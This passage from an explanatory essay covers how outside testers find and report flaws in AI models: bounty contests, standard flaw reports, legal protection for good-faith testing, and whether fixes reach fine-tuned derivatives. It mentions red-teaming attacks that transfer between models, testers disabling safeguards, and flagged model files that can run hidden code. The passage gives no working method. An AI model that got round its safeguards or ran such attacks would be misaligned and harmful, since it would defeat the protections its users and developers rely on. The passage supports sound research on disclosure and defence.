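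Other critics object that companies get skilled work almost for free. At the 2024 DEF CON event, the bounties came to about $15 per participant, and one man received nearly a third of the money. Ten teams won OpenAI's contest, fewer than 2 percent of those that submitted entries. Some judges also volunteered their time. A security firm would have charged far more to have 600 teams examine a model for three weeks, but it would also have filtered out the weak reports.

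Organisers reply that a company's own staff can't anticipate everything people will do with a model. Rumman Chowdhury, who helped run the 2023 event, told CyberScoop that the difficulty lies in how the technology interacts with people. McGregor and colleagues argue that "without effective citizen testing, AI systems are tested on citizens themselves." Participants often have their own reasons to take part. Holistic AI, one of the ten winners, for example, used its award to advertise the software it sells.

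These replies justify inviting the public, but they don't explain why people should work for so little, or why they should never learn what happened to their reports. The objection is weaker for OLMo, because the Allen Institute is a non-profit and published the reporting process and the changes to the card. Open-source software volunteers accept a similar bargain, working unpaid on something everyone can use. OpenAI could offer its contestants much the same by publishing the tests it promised.

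### Standard reports and legal protection

Most testers who find flaws do so outside contests, and many don't know where to report them. In the 2025 paper "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough", Shayne Longpre, Ruth Appel and their colleagues made three proposals, which Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) summarises. Testers would fill out a standard report with the details needed to reproduce a flaw. Companies would promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. A shared disclosure centre would pass reports to every affected developer and track who had fixed what.

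The third proposal addresses the many flaws that affect more than one model. An attack that works on one company's model often works on others trained in a similar way. For example, gpt-oss-20b and o4-mini, which come from the same company, share a flaw.

Adoption of AI flaw reporting is at an early stage. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Only three systems let people report anonymously. The paper found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. The four systems run by developers belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose best-known models are closed. Someone who finds a flaw in a hobbyist's fine-tune would have to use one of the general databases or post on the model's page.

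The same team built FLARE-AI, a website that turns a tester's answers into a standard report and suggests who should receive it. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Hugging Face advised on the design. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), the site opened in July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It doesn't keep the reports, so it can't yet show the public whether a developer fixed anything. Longpre and colleagues don't address flaws that spread through fine-tuning, which they leave to future work.

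Legal protection for testers has also advanced slowly. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists wrote that few had kept the promise. In January 2026, the bug-bounty company HackerOne published a standard commitment for its customers to adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Customers that adopt it agree not to take legal action against good-faith testers, to relax some of their terms of service, and to support testers if someone else sues them. HackerOne doesn't seem to have published a list of the companies that have signed up. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI and Anthropic have kept tighter control through their own programmes.

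People who test open weights need this protection less, because they run the model themselves and usually have no terms of service to break. A licence may still restrict them. Nvidia's earlier guardrail clause, for instance, could apply to a tester who deliberately disabled a safeguard. HackerOne's commitment could help there, but it covers only systems the adopting company owns or controls (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so a base model's developer couldn't use it to authorise tests of someone else's Space.

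### Whether corrections reach derivatives

Sven Cattell, an AI Village organiser, has argued that one-off exercises are not enough, and the group wants AI flaws tracked the way the security industry tracks software flaws. Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025) compares the idea to Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that gives each software flaw a number. A company can automatically check a list of its programs' components against the catalogue to learn which components to update.

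A catalogue of flawed base models would be harder to use. Many derivatives have no recorded parent, so their makers and users would never find a match in it.

How easily a derivative can take on a correction depends on how it was made. Quantized copies are the easiest to update, since the uploader can run the same automatic compression on the corrected weights. An adapter may not need any new training. If it adds BA to the old weights W₀, the user can try adding BA to the corrected weights W₁ instead. This works only if the two models have the same structure, and the adapter may perform worse because it was trained with W₀. The maker of a full fine-tune would normally have to repeat the training, and the maker of a merge may first have to wait for corrected versions of several parent models.

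Nobody seems to have measured how many derivatives move to a corrected base model after someone reports harmful behaviour. The nearest evidence concerns unsafe files. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, tracked 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had publicly flagged, for example because loading the file could run hidden code. People had fine-tuned 136 of these models into 419 derivatives, and the scanner had also flagged 43 of the derivatives.

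One flagged sentiment-analysis model had 24 fine-tunes. Only four used safetensors, and the other 20 kept the old format. Most of the 24 had never been scanned, so the figure of 43 flagged derivatives is probably too low. But a flag doesn't prove that a file contains an attack, and some of the fine-tunes may be abandoned experiments. The four safetensors versions aren't evidence that their makers heeded a warning, because training software may have chosen the format.

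Application developers seem to have paid just as little attention. Nguyen and colleagues found 3,757 of the flagged models in the code of 5,040 GitHub projects. They examined how developers loaded the models in a smaller set of projects and found no sign that any of them checked where a model came from or cleaned the file first. Some had turned on a setting that lets a downloaded model run its own code. The counts can't show how many developers chose a model after the scanner flagged it, but the developers of these projects evidently left the models in their code despite the warnings.

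Unless users notice the flaw and complain, a correction to a model's behaviour will probably spread even more slowly than a change of file format, which takes minutes and leaves behaviour unchanged. The correction may require new training and could make the derivative model worse at its intended task.

Makers of derivatives could also find flaws themselves by testing before they upload. OpenAI did this testing with its gpt-oss-safeguard fine-tunes. Although it didn't intend them for conversation, it tested their safety in chat because people could use open models that way. It reused its earlier worst-case results for biology and hacking, reasoning that the new training had added no data on either subject. Cisco later attacked the fine-tunes itself and found they weren't consistently more resistant than the original models.

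Few community uploaders seem to do anything similar, and their model cards rarely mention safety measures. Some may test without writing about it, but a hobbyist who has trained a model to write poetry has little reason to spend more time checking whether it still refuses dangerous requests.

*Safety Direction Adapter* offers a way to repair a fine-tune without relying on its uploader. It is meant for organisations deciding whether to deploy, block or patch somebody else's fine-tune. They can add the patch without further training, even if they don't know exactly how the fine-tune was made. A company with customers to protect has more reason to do this than the uploader had, but it first has to test the model and find the problem.
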